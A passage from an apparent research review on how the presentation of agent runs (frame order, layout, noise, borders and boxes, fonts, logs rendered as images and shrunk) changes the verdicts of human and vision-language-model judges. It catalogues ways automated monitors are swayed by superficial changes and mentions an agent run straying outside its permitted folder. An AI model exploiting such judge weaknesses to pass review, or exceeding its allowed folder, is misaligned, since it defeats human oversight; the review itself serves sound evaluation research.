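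Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues followed their comparison of flowcharts, cited text and checklists with a controlled experiment. Twelve new participants gave yes-or-no verdicts on eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, which has since been superseded. The ordinary display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new display added a checklist of requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from both to the relevant steps.

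| Display | Correct | Seconds per task | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source links and steps | 75% | 168 | 4.8 |
| HANSEL | 82% | 130 | 6.1 |
| Steps and screenshots | 73% | 233 | 4.2 |
| Steps with checklist and assumptions | 77% | 221 | 4.6 |

In both studies, people worked faster and felt more confident with the new display, but their accuracy didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. With HANSEL, they submitted four more correct answers out of 56. The times for HANSEL and its ordinary counterpart include only tasks that people got right.

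In the checklist study, the new display raised accuracy by two verdicts out of 48. The reported averages imply that people accepted all 24 right answers with the new display, up from 22 with the old one, but caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the checklist (4.8 on average) than with the ordinary display (3.6). These averages are imprecise because each comes from only 11 mistakes. A plausible cause of the difference is that the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark.

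HANSEL saved time partly because people redid the agent's work less often. With HANSEL, they finished half of the tasks they got right without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary display. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right. That would be risky if HANSEL omitted a relevant page. In a separate test, its selection included about 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant.

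Neither experiment can rule out a moderate effect on verdicts. If we treat the verdicts as independent, accuracy would have to differ by roughly 15 to 17 percentage points to be statistically significant in studies of this size. A shift of 9 points, as in the slow-motion experiment, would probably go undetected.

Both new displays also changed several things at once, including the highlighting, the links and the amount of explanation. Zhao and colleagues likewise compared whole interfaces on the same runs. Their eight participants reported less effort and frustration with the new interface but gave no verdicts. There still seems to be no evidence on how a single display choice, such as color or crop, changes people's verdicts on the same agent run.

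## Experiments that redraw the same content for a model judge

People remember a run they have judged, so researchers usually have to show different displays to different people. A model can judge a dozen versions of the same run without remembering the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues present the most thorough experiment of this kind, the GridWM-Judge benchmark, in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*. They keep a run fixed, vary how it is drawn, and ask ten vision-language models whether the run succeeded. The models include GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded.

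### Grid worlds and matched failures

The runs take place in MiniGrid, a collection of small two-dimensional worlds in which an agent moves from cell to cell, picks up keys and opens doors. The main tests of presentation use 18 successful runs, six from each of three worlds. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to fetch a key of the right color, unlock a door and reach a target object. In RedBlueDoor, it has to open a red door before a blue one. In MultiRoom, it has to pass through several rooms to reach a goal. A planning program finds a short successful route, so the agent never wanders or makes mistakes.

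Each successful run has a matching counterfactual failure. In MultiRoom, for example, the researchers remove the goal before replaying the same actions, so the agent opens the same doors and walks through the same rooms but finds nothing at the end. The simulator checks both outcomes, so the right verdicts don't depend on human labels. A third version of each run still succeeds but hides some early evidence, such as the key before the agent picks it up.

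The judge sees a storyboard of key moments, reads the goal, and answers yes or no. The researchers vary the presentation in five ways. They add mild noise to the images, adjust the style (color, contrast, brightness or sharpness), or show the frames in reverse order. They also add a sentence suggesting that the run may have succeeded or failed, and they switch between one combined image and separate numbered images.

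### Verdicts that depend only on the events

Zhang and colleagues state their principle as

*Ŷ* ⊥ *Φ* | *S*

Here *S* is what happened in the run, *Φ* is how it was presented, and *Ŷ* is the verdict. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". If you already know what happened, learning how the run was presented shouldn't help you predict the verdict. The paper calls this State-Conditional Invariance. It resembles Kindlmann and Scheidegger's Representation Invariance, but applies to a judge rather than a picture. The condition "given *S*" matters because a good judge should change its verdict when the events change.

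The benchmark has two main measures of stability. Nuisance stability is the share of altered versions that get the same verdict as the plain version. Judge consistency is stricter. It is the share of runs in which every version gets the same verdict. Suppose a judge sees ten runs, each in a plain, a noisy and a restyled version, and changes its verdict on one noisy version. Its nuisance stability is 19/20, or 95%, and its consistency is 9/10, or 90%.

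The benchmark measures how well a judge tells success from failure by its intervention discrimination rate, the share of pairs in which the judge accepts the successful run and rejects the matching failure. A judge that ignored the pictures and accepted runs at random with probability *q* would get *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs right on average, which is at most 25%.

### Noise, style and reversed order

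The researchers compared 1,080 matched pairs each for noise, style and frame order. In each pair, the same model judged the same run once with the change and once without. The table shows how many correct verdicts became wrong ("spoiled") and how many wrong verdicts became correct ("rescued").

| Change | Spoiled | Rescued | Change in accuracy | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 59 | 75 | +1.5 points | 12.4% |
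| Style | 46 | 55 | +0.8 points | 9.4% |
| Reversed order | 136 | 92 | −4.1 points | 21.1% |

Noise turned 75 of 1,080 verdicts from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points while 12.4% of verdicts flipped. The flip rate is about eight times the net change in accuracy for noise, eleven times for style and five times for reversed order. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that noise was harmless or even slightly helpful. Noise adds no evidence to an image, so the 75 corrections probably mean that many verdicts were borderline.

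The counts do not measure how many verdicts would have flipped if the judge had seen the same picture twice. Zhang and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but acknowledge that commercial services' answers can still vary. Some of the 12.4% is therefore probably ordinary inconsistency.

Label changes also canceled out in a text-labeling experiment. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models 200 sentences with phrases such as "kick the bucket", asked how figurative each phrase was, and told the models to ignore any image. Adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning still changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one with the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with human labels stayed about the same, at 54.4% with no image and 53.7% and 54.7% with the two kinds of image. As a control, the researchers kept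 the image and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of the labels.

When the two images in that experiment led to different labels, only 37% of those labels moved toward the meaning in the picture. The mere presence of an image seems to have made the judges' labels less stable, which is harder to correct for than a consistent shift in one direction.

### Why none of the 180 comparisons passed

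The split of 59 to 75 for noise could be chance. Because each pair contains the same run, McNemar's test uses only the verdicts that changed. If noise has no net effect, a changed verdict is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if there is no net effect. For the pooled counts, it is about 0.20 for noise, 0.43 for style and 0.004 for reversed order.

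The result for reversed order may be less convincing than it looks, because this calculation treats the 1,080 pairs as independent. They come from only 18 groups of runs, which every model judged repeatedly. If two or three of those groups are hard to follow in reverse, they could account for many of the spoiled verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues tested smaller sets of pairs separately, making 60 comparisons each for noise, style and order. These 180 comparisons had an average of 18 pairs each. At the usual 5% level, 180 tests would produce up to nine false alarms on average even if presentation had no effect. Holm's correction guards against this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/180, or about 0.00028, the next below 0.05/179, and so on until one fails. None of the 180 comparisons was significant after this correction.

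With so few pairs, hardly any comparison could have reached significance, so the result rules out only very large shifts. If *k* verdicts change, all in the same direction, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)^*k*. Getting below the corrected threshold of 0.00028 would therefore take at least 13 such changes among the 18 verdicts. Even without the correction, a comparison would need six. On average, noise changed about two verdicts per comparison, and reversing the order changed about four.

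The researchers also ran a larger check with 101 groups of runs and 12 comparisons, and none of the comparisons passed the correction either. If each comparison used all 101 groups, nine changes, all in the same direction, would have been enough to pass. This is better evidence that the net shifts are small, but not that flips are rare.

If 12.4% of verdicts flip, an evaluator would need about 4,400 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 1.5 points. Measuring the flip rate takes far fewer pairs.

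### What frame order does to a judge

Reversing the frames differs from adding noise because order can be part of the evidence. In RedBlueDoor, a judge that reads the reversed frames as if they ran forward will see the agent open the blue door first, which is a failure. Without labels, the reversed storyboard would show a different run, but Zhang and colleagues describe their frame orders as explicitly indexed, so a careful judge could put the frames back in sequence.

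Many vision-language models seem to make little use of the order of video frames. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) compares videos in their true order with shuffled versions, and in 38 of 41 comparisons the confidence interval for the benefit of true order includes zero. The basic version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.1% of one set of questions correctly with ordered frames, 40.0% with shuffled frames and 17.1% with no frames, so it used the frames but apparently not their order. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports a similar result for videos of faces, where Qwen3-VL scored 55.1% with ordered frames and 55.4% with shuffled frames.

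Models that do use frame order are more sensitive to reversal. *ORDO* (2026) describes training that teaches models to attend to the sequence of frames. On a test of motion, shuffling or reversing the frames lowered accuracy by about 9 points for the original models and by 24 to 30 points for the trained ones. When the researchers played clips backward, the two trained models chose the answer that was right for the reversed clip, such as "decelerating" instead of "accelerating", in 54.5% and 47.3% of cases, compared with 19.9% and 25.8% for the originals. A judge whose verdict stays the same after reversal may therefore have worked out the true sequence from the labels, or it may have ignored the sequence.

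Frame order can have large practical effects when a model scores progress. In a robot-learning experiment in *ARS* (2026), a model estimated how complete a task was at each frame of a recording, and researchers used the estimates to choose segments for training a robot. With frames in chronological order, the estimates showed no progress in 95.2% of segments. Only 3.6% of segments remained for training, and the resulting robot never succeeded. With shuffled frames, 14.8% remained and the robot succeeded 34.1% of the time. Ordinary imitation learning did better than either, at 44.2%. Chronological order worked better in another test from the same paper, in which some instructions didn't match the recordings.

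### One combined image or several

Switching between one combined image and separate images changed far more verdicts than noise or style did. Zhang and colleagues compared 1,620 pairs for each version of the runs. Verdicts flipped in 35.7% of pairs for the successful runs and 25.6% for the counterfactual failures. On the successful runs, separate images corrected 277 verdicts and made 274 wrong, so accuracy barely changed. On the failures, they corrected 328 and made 84 wrong, raising accuracy by 15 points. The confidence interval for that gain is wide, from about 3 to 27 points, and Zhang and colleagues call the result exploratory.

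The layout affected individual models in opposite ways. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful runs when they were shown in a combined image and 78% when they were shown in separate images. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 67% in the combined image and none in separate images. Of 270 finer comparisons of the two layouts, ten remained significant after Holm's correction. If each comparison had 18 pairs, as seems likely from the numbers, at least 14 verdicts must have changed in the same direction in each of those ten.

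The average discrimination rate across the ten models rose from 16% to 34% with separate images. Five models improved and five stayed the same. The p-value was 0.063, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but that is the lowest value a test based on five differences can give (2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625). The result is only suggestive because the sample of models was too small.

The prompt wording and the dates of the runs also differed, so not all of this can be attributed to layout. Wording alone can have effects of this size. In another test with identical images, GPT-5.4 accepted 83% of successful runs when the prompt asked for a direct verdict and 45% when it asked for a structured rationale. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's acceptance rate from 26% to 52%.

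Suggestive wording also affects accuracy, but the direction varies by model. Rewording the framing for runs in MiniWorld, a set of three-dimensional worlds, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 12.

The date of a test can matter because the software that runs a model changes. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on simulated customer-support runs in August 2026 and again in October on a newer version of the software. The model was given only the customer's request and the agent's reply, so it couldn't have detected the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. For these types, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs in August and between 20% and 26% in October, with the same prompt. Only its general tendency to label runs faulty had changed. A researcher who tests two renderings months apart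 could mistake a change like this for an effect of the rendering.

### Adding facts in text

Zhang and colleagues also tested giving the judge facts about the run in text. The judge sees a successful run, has to work out the goal from it, and then judges another run. The table gives the discrimination rates of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 98 pairs from nine worlds.

| Evidence | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
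|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.469 | 0.602 |
| Facts in text | 0.765 | 0.929 |
| Both | 0.765 | 0.990 |

Both models improved a great deal, but this doesn't show that text is a better format than images. The researchers left the goal, the reward and the outcome out of the text, but they still chose which other facts to include, and choosing relevant facts is part of the judge's task. The text may also give details that are unclear or missing in the selected frames. A fair test of format would need text that contains exactly what the images show.

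The gains do suggest that the judges' main difficulty was reading the pictures. With images, GPT-5.4 identified the goal 40.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.5%, but with text both were right more than 90% of the time. In a simpler test, GPT-5.4 correctly described the cell directly in front of the agent in only 44% of single frames. If a judge can't tell whether there is a door in front of the agent, noise or a new layout could easily change its guess.

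It is less certain how far the gain extends to other worlds. For GPT-5.4, the confidence interval excludes zero when the researchers resample pairs of runs but includes zero when they resample whole worlds, so the improvement may depend on which of the nine worlds were in the test.

### Why a judge that always says "fail" looks stable

A judge that rejects every run has perfect nuisance stability and consistency and no verdict flips. It also rejects every counterfactual failure, and it can do all this without understanding the pictures. But its discrimination rate is zero, because it never accepts a successful run.

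Some real judges come close. In the expanded version of the test with an example run, each judge saw 432 matched pairs.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 53.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 93.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B are both right about half the time overall, but Sonnet would look excellent in a test of only failures, and Qwen would look perfect in a test of only successes. A judge that rarely accepts a run also can't flip its verdict often between renderings. If it accepts 4% of runs in each of two renderings, its flip rate can't exceed 8%, because each flip requires an acceptance in one of them.

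The benchmark's conditional discrimination rate can mislead when a judge accepts few successful runs, because it counts only the pairs in which the judge accepted the successful run. In a test without example runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 4.3% of 442 successful runs, or about 19, and rejected the matching failure for each of those runs, so its conditional rate was 1.000. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on the measure in such cases, and they label a judge degenerate if it accepts fewer than 10% of successful runs.

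GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent between layouts on the original 18 successful runs, but it accepted only 6% of them, compared with 52% of the 442 successful runs in the larger set. Its consistency on the smaller set is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave on other runs.

### Brightness, borders and boxes

Other researchers have altered pictures in ways closer to a designer's choices, though their judges scored images or answers instead of agent runs. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight models score how well 500 computer-generated images matched the instructions used to generate them. They then made changes that left the content alone, such as brightening the images, adding black borders or drawing boxes around objects. The table shows the lowest and highest changes in average score across the types of image tested, for five of the judges.

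| Judge | Brighter image | Black border | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% to +6% | +2% to +11% | −2% to +18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +2% to +11% | +2% to +17% | −8% to +7% |
| GPT-4o | −2% to +14% | −6% to +14% | +6% to +80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0% to +5% | +1% to +5% | −7% to +5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0% to +16% | +1% to +21% | −6% to +28% |

Brightness and borders mostly raised scores modestly. Boxes had the most variable effect, and they changed GPT-4o's scores far more than those of the other models. With boxes, GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05. Adding text to the image also tended to raise scores, especially for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Many of the original scores were low, so the percentages can make small differences look large. For example, GPT-4.1's 11% increase for borders on animal images was only 0.13 points.

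Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but the evidence is weaker for some than for others. They count how often a change raised the average score for a type of image. For GPT-4o-mini, this happened in 22 of 34 cases. If the changes had no systematic effect, we would expect about 17, and 22 or more would occur about 6% of the time. The study also reports averages rather than changes on individual images, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

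Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes reduced the increase caused by borders only from 10.4% to 10.1%. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the increase to 7.4% but made it react more to boxes. Judges that compared two images side by side also favored altered ones. In four of the five types of image, the alteration reversed which of two sets won more often.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, as judges of written answers to questions about images. They applied eight to ten visual changes at once, including a rotation or flip, different contrast, and film grain. Their stability score for an answer is

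1 − |*y* − *ŷ*| / max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*)

where *y* is the original score out of ten and *ŷ* is the score after the change. The average stability was 0.835. For an answer that originally scored 8, this corresponds to a shift of about 1.2 points in either direction.

Much of that shift may be ordinary inconsistency. The average variance between repeated runs was 0.8, which alone could make two scores for the same answer differ by about a point. But the visual changes also had some effect. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained for judging, gave the same scores on every repeat, and its stability was still only 0.869. Turning an image upside down or mirroring it also isn't always neutral, since it makes text harder to read and can swap left and right.

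This experiment shows that a judge can look reliable while largely ignoring the image, just as a judge that always answers "fail" can. GPT-4.1 mini had a stability of 0.887 under the visual changes, among the higher scores. But when the researchers replaced the image with an unrelated one, it lowered its scores by an average of only 16% of the possible amount, and by only 5% when the image was entirely black. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning is the better judge of the two. It was less stable under the visual changes, at 0.842, but it lowered its scores by 96% of the possible amount for unrelated images.

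A judge may also read the picture correctly and still fail to use it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) kept the picture fixed and altered details in the answers to contradict it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of pairs. In more than half of those failures, it had correctly answered a direct question about the same detail. A clearer image would not have prevented those errors, because the judge relied on the written answer instead of the picture.

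### From grids and photographs to agent runs

These results don't give a flip rate for judges of real agents. The runs in GridWM-Judge are short, contain almost no text, and come from a planner that never makes a mistake. A judge of the 40-call run would have to read file paths and command output, and might have to decide whether the agent was right to look outside its folder. Judges of real agents also see text logs, sometimes drawn as images, and screenshots that vary in number and resolution.

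The same judge can behave differently in different simulated worlds. In a set of realistic three-dimensional rooms, GPT-5.4 accepted 28% of successful runs and rejected 90% of failed runs. In the larger set of grid worlds, it accepted 52% of successful runs and rejected 63% of failed runs. Moving to a code repository or a phone screen could change a judge's behavior at least as much.

The experiments on generated images also differ from agent runs in that the judges scored the images themselves. Brightness or framing might have influenced their impression of quality, even though they were asked how well the image matched an instruction. In an agent's run, a screenshot is only evidence of what the agent did. But screenshots can vary in closely similar ways. An app may be in dark mode, a viewer may add black bars around a phone screen, and an evaluation tool may draw a box around the button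 that the agent pressed. Boxes had the largest effects for GPT-4o, so marking the agent's clicks seems the most worthwhile of these choices to test on real runs.

Newer models may be less affected. In the experiment by Omar and colleagues, images changed about 16% of the labels from the seven judges that agreed best with people and about 26% of the labels from the other six. They changed only about 10% of GPT-5.2's labels. If many of the flips in GridWM-Judge happened because the models could barely make out the pictures, models with better vision should flip less often. But better vision won't necessarily help with the errors that Park and colleagues found, because the judge could already see the relevant detail.

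## Experiments that turn text logs into images

An agent's log is mostly text, but a model sometimes receives it as an image. An evaluator may have only a screenshot of a terminal or dashboard, or may convert the text to an image to use fewer tokens, as Feng and colleagues did with AgentOCR. The model may be unable to read text that looks clear on the evaluator's screen.

### How a long log shrinks

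The software that runs a vision-language model first shrinks any image that exceeds the model's limits. It then cuts the image into square patches, and each patch becomes roughly one token. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels for Claude models, and OpenAI lists 32 by 32 for many of its models.

If an evaluator draws a 300-line log with 16 pixels per line, the image is 4,800 pixels high. Claude models before version 4.7 work with at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side, which leaves about 5 pixels per line. Each patch of the image then contains parts of five or six lines, and the letters are probably too small to read.

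Newer models allow larger images. The table assumes that the original image is 800 pixels wide.

| Model | Size after shrinking | Pixels per line | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 261 × 1,568 | 5.2 | 560 |
| GPT-5.2 | 341 × 2,048 | 6.8 | 845 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 429 × 2,576 | 8.6 | 1,472 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 640 × 3,840 | 12.8 | 2,880 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 800 × 4,800 | 16 | 4,500 |

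If the lines average 60 characters and a token of text is about four characters, the same log takes about 4,500 tokens as text. A full-size image therefore saves no tokens, and the savings in the other rows come from making the letters smaller. The newer Claude models don't shrink the log if it is split into three images of 100 lines each, but together those images take 5,046 tokens.

Short texts can take much more computation to process as images than as text. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, drew short questions on a canvas of 1,280 by 720 pixels. For five of the six models they measured, the images took 1.4 to 4.7 times as much computation as the text, probably because much of the canvas was blank.

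Google limits images by tokens instead of pixels. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models use 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at most. At the default setting, the 300-line log would get fewer than four tokens per line.

An evaluator may not notice that an image has been shrunk, because this normally happens without an error message. Replacing an older Claude model with a newer one also changes how large the text appears to the judge, so a team can't attribute every changed verdict to the new model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes a setting that rejects an oversized image instead of shrinking it, which would at least alert the evaluator to the problem.

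### The same questions as text and as images

Sun and colleagues tested seven models under five conditions. The models received each question entirely as text, entirely as an image, or as an image with typed instructions. In the other two conditions, they had to transcribe the image before answering, either in the same response or in a separate step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models in the text-only and image-only conditions.

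| Test | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, image | Qwen3-VL-8B, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, image | InternVL3-8B, text | InternVL3-8B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 92.3 | 90.9 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 59.8 | 33.9 |
| School science (ARC) | 96.3 | 95.5 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 90.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 81.3 | 80.1 | 43.8 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 95.8 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 30.7 | 78.0 | 42.5 |

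GPT-5.2, the strongest of the seven and since superseded, lost at most 1.4 percentage points on these tests and solved all 164 programming problems in both formats. Even a small model, InternVL3.5-8B, the successor to InternVL3-8B, was as accurate from images as from text on both school science and math.

A judge, however, would probably get typed instructions and an image of the log, and even GPT-5.2 did worse in that format than with text alone. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 85% on math and from 100% to 71% on programming. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 95% of the math problems correctly as text and 95% as images alone, but only 4% as images with typed instructions. Those instructions asked for only the final answer inside a pair of tags, which may have discouraged some models from working through the problem, though the all-text prompt contained a similar request.

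On questions about whole research papers, GPT-5.2 scored 77% from pictures of the pages but only 52% from the text. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because such models have seen many document pages in training. But GPT-5.2 still scored 71% when the researchers drew the plain text as images, so most of the gain didn't depend on realistic pages. Something about the text version, such as its formatting, may have lowered the scores.

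In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result for GPT-5.2. They tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, most with a picture, and showed the wording of each question either as text or as an image. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 57.8% when the wording was an image, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. The drops for other models ranged from 0.3 to 31 points.

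Part of this test uses MMLU questions that have no accompanying picture. GPT-5.2 lost 13 points on those, compared with 1.4 points on MMLU in the other study. It also did worse on the text versions, scoring 83% instead of 92%, so the two groups may have used different prompts or reasoning settings, as well as different questions. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend a good deal on the test setup, even for the same model.

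### Fonts, colors and letter size

Sun and colleagues also redrew the questions in three ways: with inverted colors, in a monospaced font, and in a handwriting font. The choice of version changed accuracy by up to 38 points. They compared each version with the default on 20 combinations of model and test, and 38 of the 60 comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction.

| Version | Significant comparisons, out of 20 |
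|---|---|
| Inverted colors | 12 |
| Monospaced font | 11 |
| Handwriting font | 15 |

Only the handwriting font lowered accuracy on average. Monospaced text and light text on a dark background, both common in terminals, each made a significant difference in more than half of their comparisons, but some models did better with them and others worse. The grid-world experiment found no significant differences for noise, style or frame order, but its samples were far smaller than those here, where most tests have more than a thousand questions.

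Illegible letters alone do not explain the handwriting results. When two of the models transcribed handwriting samples, they got only 0.5% to 1.7% of the characters wrong, and their transcription errors did not predict which questions they got wrong. Small error rates could still matter in a log, where one wrong character might be enough to confuse two folders with similar names. If a model has an independent 1% chance of misreading each character, it has a 33% chance of making at least one mistake in a 40-character file path.

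Most models were about as accurate at half the original resolution as at full resolution, but their accuracy dropped sharply below that. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, two small models did worst with 9-point text and best with 32- to 48-point text. At 64 points, their accuracy leveled off or fell slightly, perhaps because the lines wrapped more often. Arial, Cambria and Times New Roman gave similar results, but Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.5% in Arial to 64.5% in a brush-script font.

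A model can read text correctly without noticing how it looks. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 15 models 250 images of text and asked four-choice questions about its font, size, style and color. Thirteen of the models identified the color at least 89% of the time. No model identified the style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic) more than 34% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Models often answered "regular" whatever the style. Gemini 3 Flash had the best scores for font (81%) and size (52%).

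A model like these may therefore miss the emphasis if a designer bolds the two stray calls in the 40-call run, but it would probably detect red text. The study tested whether models could name the color, but not whether they would treat a red line as more serious.

### Shorter reasoning from images

Sun and colleagues argue that models lose accuracy mainly because they reason less when the question is an image. On the math problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters on average when the question was text and 32 when it was an image. In one problem, a hiker has walked 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in 2 hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour. The model worked out from the text that the hiker had one hour left and must walk at 6 miles per hour, but when given the image it answered 12 without showing any work.

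To test whether more reasoning would help, the researchers added "Please think step-by-step" to the image. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the math problems rose from 31% to 87%, and InternVL3-8B's from 43% to 71%. Pixtral-12B improved from 8% to 73%, but it had scored 4% on the original text version, so its lack of reasoning was not specific to images.

Shorter answers can't fully explain the accuracy gap between images and text. On the math problems, InternVL3-8B wrote slightly more from images than from text (142 words compared with 131), yet its accuracy was 35 points lower. On MMLU, it often copied out the text in the image before answering, which made its responses about 25 times as long, but it still got fewer questions right. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully establish what causes the gap.

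The shortening matters because a judge can easily give a verdict of TRUE or FALSE without reasoning. A judge might read every line of an image correctly and still not compare the file paths with the permitted folder.

### Agents that read their own history as images

In *Reading Is Not Reasoning*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answered factual questions by searching a collection of documents, with at most four steps per question. One agent read its history as text. The other, AgentOCR, read the same kind of history as an image.

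The researchers took 10,000 decision points from the text agent's runs and gave AgentOCR the same question and history at each one. AgentOCR chose a different type of action in 29% of cases. About 2,650 decisions changed from searching to answering and about 260 from answering to searching, a net shift of 24 percentage points toward answering. AgentOCR answered 52% of the time when the text agent had chosen to search again, but searched only 5% of the time when the text agent had chosen to answer. After the first search results, AgentOCR answered 55% of the time, compared with 30% for the text agent.

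A model judge also scored complete runs by both agents without knowing which agent produced each run. It gave the text agent higher scores for using evidence, deciding when to stop, and three other qualities. AgentOCR therefore seems to have stopped too early, not just worked more efficiently.

The researchers trained the two agents separately, one on text histories and the other on images, so they were different models by the time of the comparison, and the image format alone doesn't account for the 29%. Two agents trained separately on text might also disagree at many of these points, but the study doesn't include that comparison. The decision points came from the text agent's runs, so some may have been unlike anything AgentOCR encountered in its own runs.

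A later agent that also read images but was trained differently disagreed with the text agent in only about 20% of cases, so at least some of the original disagreement came from the training.

Compressing the history images by a factor of 2.5 also reduced the share of correct answers from 43.5% to 35.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of that later agent. The average number of searches rose from 1.83 to 2.15, which used up some of the tokens saved. At that compression, the history has about 9 pixels per line, close to what newer Claude models get from the 300-line log. Those models could show a similar drop, but they may read small text better than the small Qwen model in this experiment.

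### Training and transcription as remedies

Both research groups used a model's behavior with text to train the same kind of model to work with images. Sun and colleagues collected a model's correct solutions to text questions, then trained it to produce the same solutions from images of the questions. Training on about 7,000 math examples took about two hours on one graphics processor. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of math problems rose from 31% to 93%, close to its 94% accuracy on text.

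This training also improved accuracy on other subjects. After training on math, InternVL3-8B improved from 34% to 68% on images of MMLU questions. In one case, however, the gap between text and image accuracy closed partly because text accuracy fell. When Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on MMLU, its accuracy dropped from 78% to 72% on the text questions and barely changed on the images.

Fan and colleagues trained their later agent, CAPS, in two stages. CAPS first learned to imitate the text agent's successful runs, with each history converted to an image. Then, as CAPS practiced, the text agent read the same history as text, and the training moved CAPS's word choices closer to the text agent's. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 7-billion-parameter agents completed correctly.

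| Task | AgentOCR | CAPS | Text agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching | 40.1 | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| Simulated household tasks | 81.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 |

CAPS used 51% fewer history tokens per step than the text agent on the search tasks and 63% fewer on the household tasks. Using images instead of text histories in the first stage of training raised accuracy on the search questions from 40.7% to 42.9% when the agent then practiced without the text agent's guidance.

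An evaluator who uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, but can transcribe the images into text first. The benefit depends on how good the transcription is. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 52.3% of questions correctly from images and 59.1% from the original text. A recent transcription program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, raised the model's score on the images to 56.0%, but an older one, Tesseract, lowered it to 33.2%.

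Having the model transcribe the image can also lower its accuracy. Transcribing math problems in a separate step raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 43% to 88% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 97% to 68%. Using the original text log, if it is available, avoids this problem.

### From reading a log to judging it

The models in these experiments solved problems, read text or chose actions. None of the experiments tested whether a model judges an agent's run differently when it sees the text log as an image. In the grid-world experiment, judges did better with facts in text, but the text and the images did not contain the same information.

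Fan and colleagues made the closest comparison, using 4,000 questions they wrote about agents' histories, such as what the agent had last searched for. The same Qwen2.5-VL-7B model, without further training, answered 90.0% correctly from text and 82.8% from images. Only the format changed, unlike in the comparison of the two agents' actions.

The effect could be larger than the 7-point difference suggests. At least 7% of the answers must have changed between right and wrong, and as many as 27% could have if the model made its mistakes with text and with images on entirely different questions.

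The model's accuracy with images also varied by type of question. It was right 99% of the time about whether a keyword appeared in the history, but only 67% of the time when it had to find a year or number. A judge that read the 40-call run equally well would probably notice the name of the neighboring folder in the log, but it would be less reliable at reading which call edited the settings file or how many tests had passed.

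Training the model as an agent made it better at its task but worse at reading its history from images. AgentOCR answered 78.2% of the history questions correctly from images and CAPS 73.7%, while both still scored above 89% from text. CAPS was nevertheless the best of the three at answering questions by searching. How well a model performs as an agent working from images may therefore not reliably predict how accurately it would read another agent's log.

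## Judges of real agent runs: steps, crops and resolution

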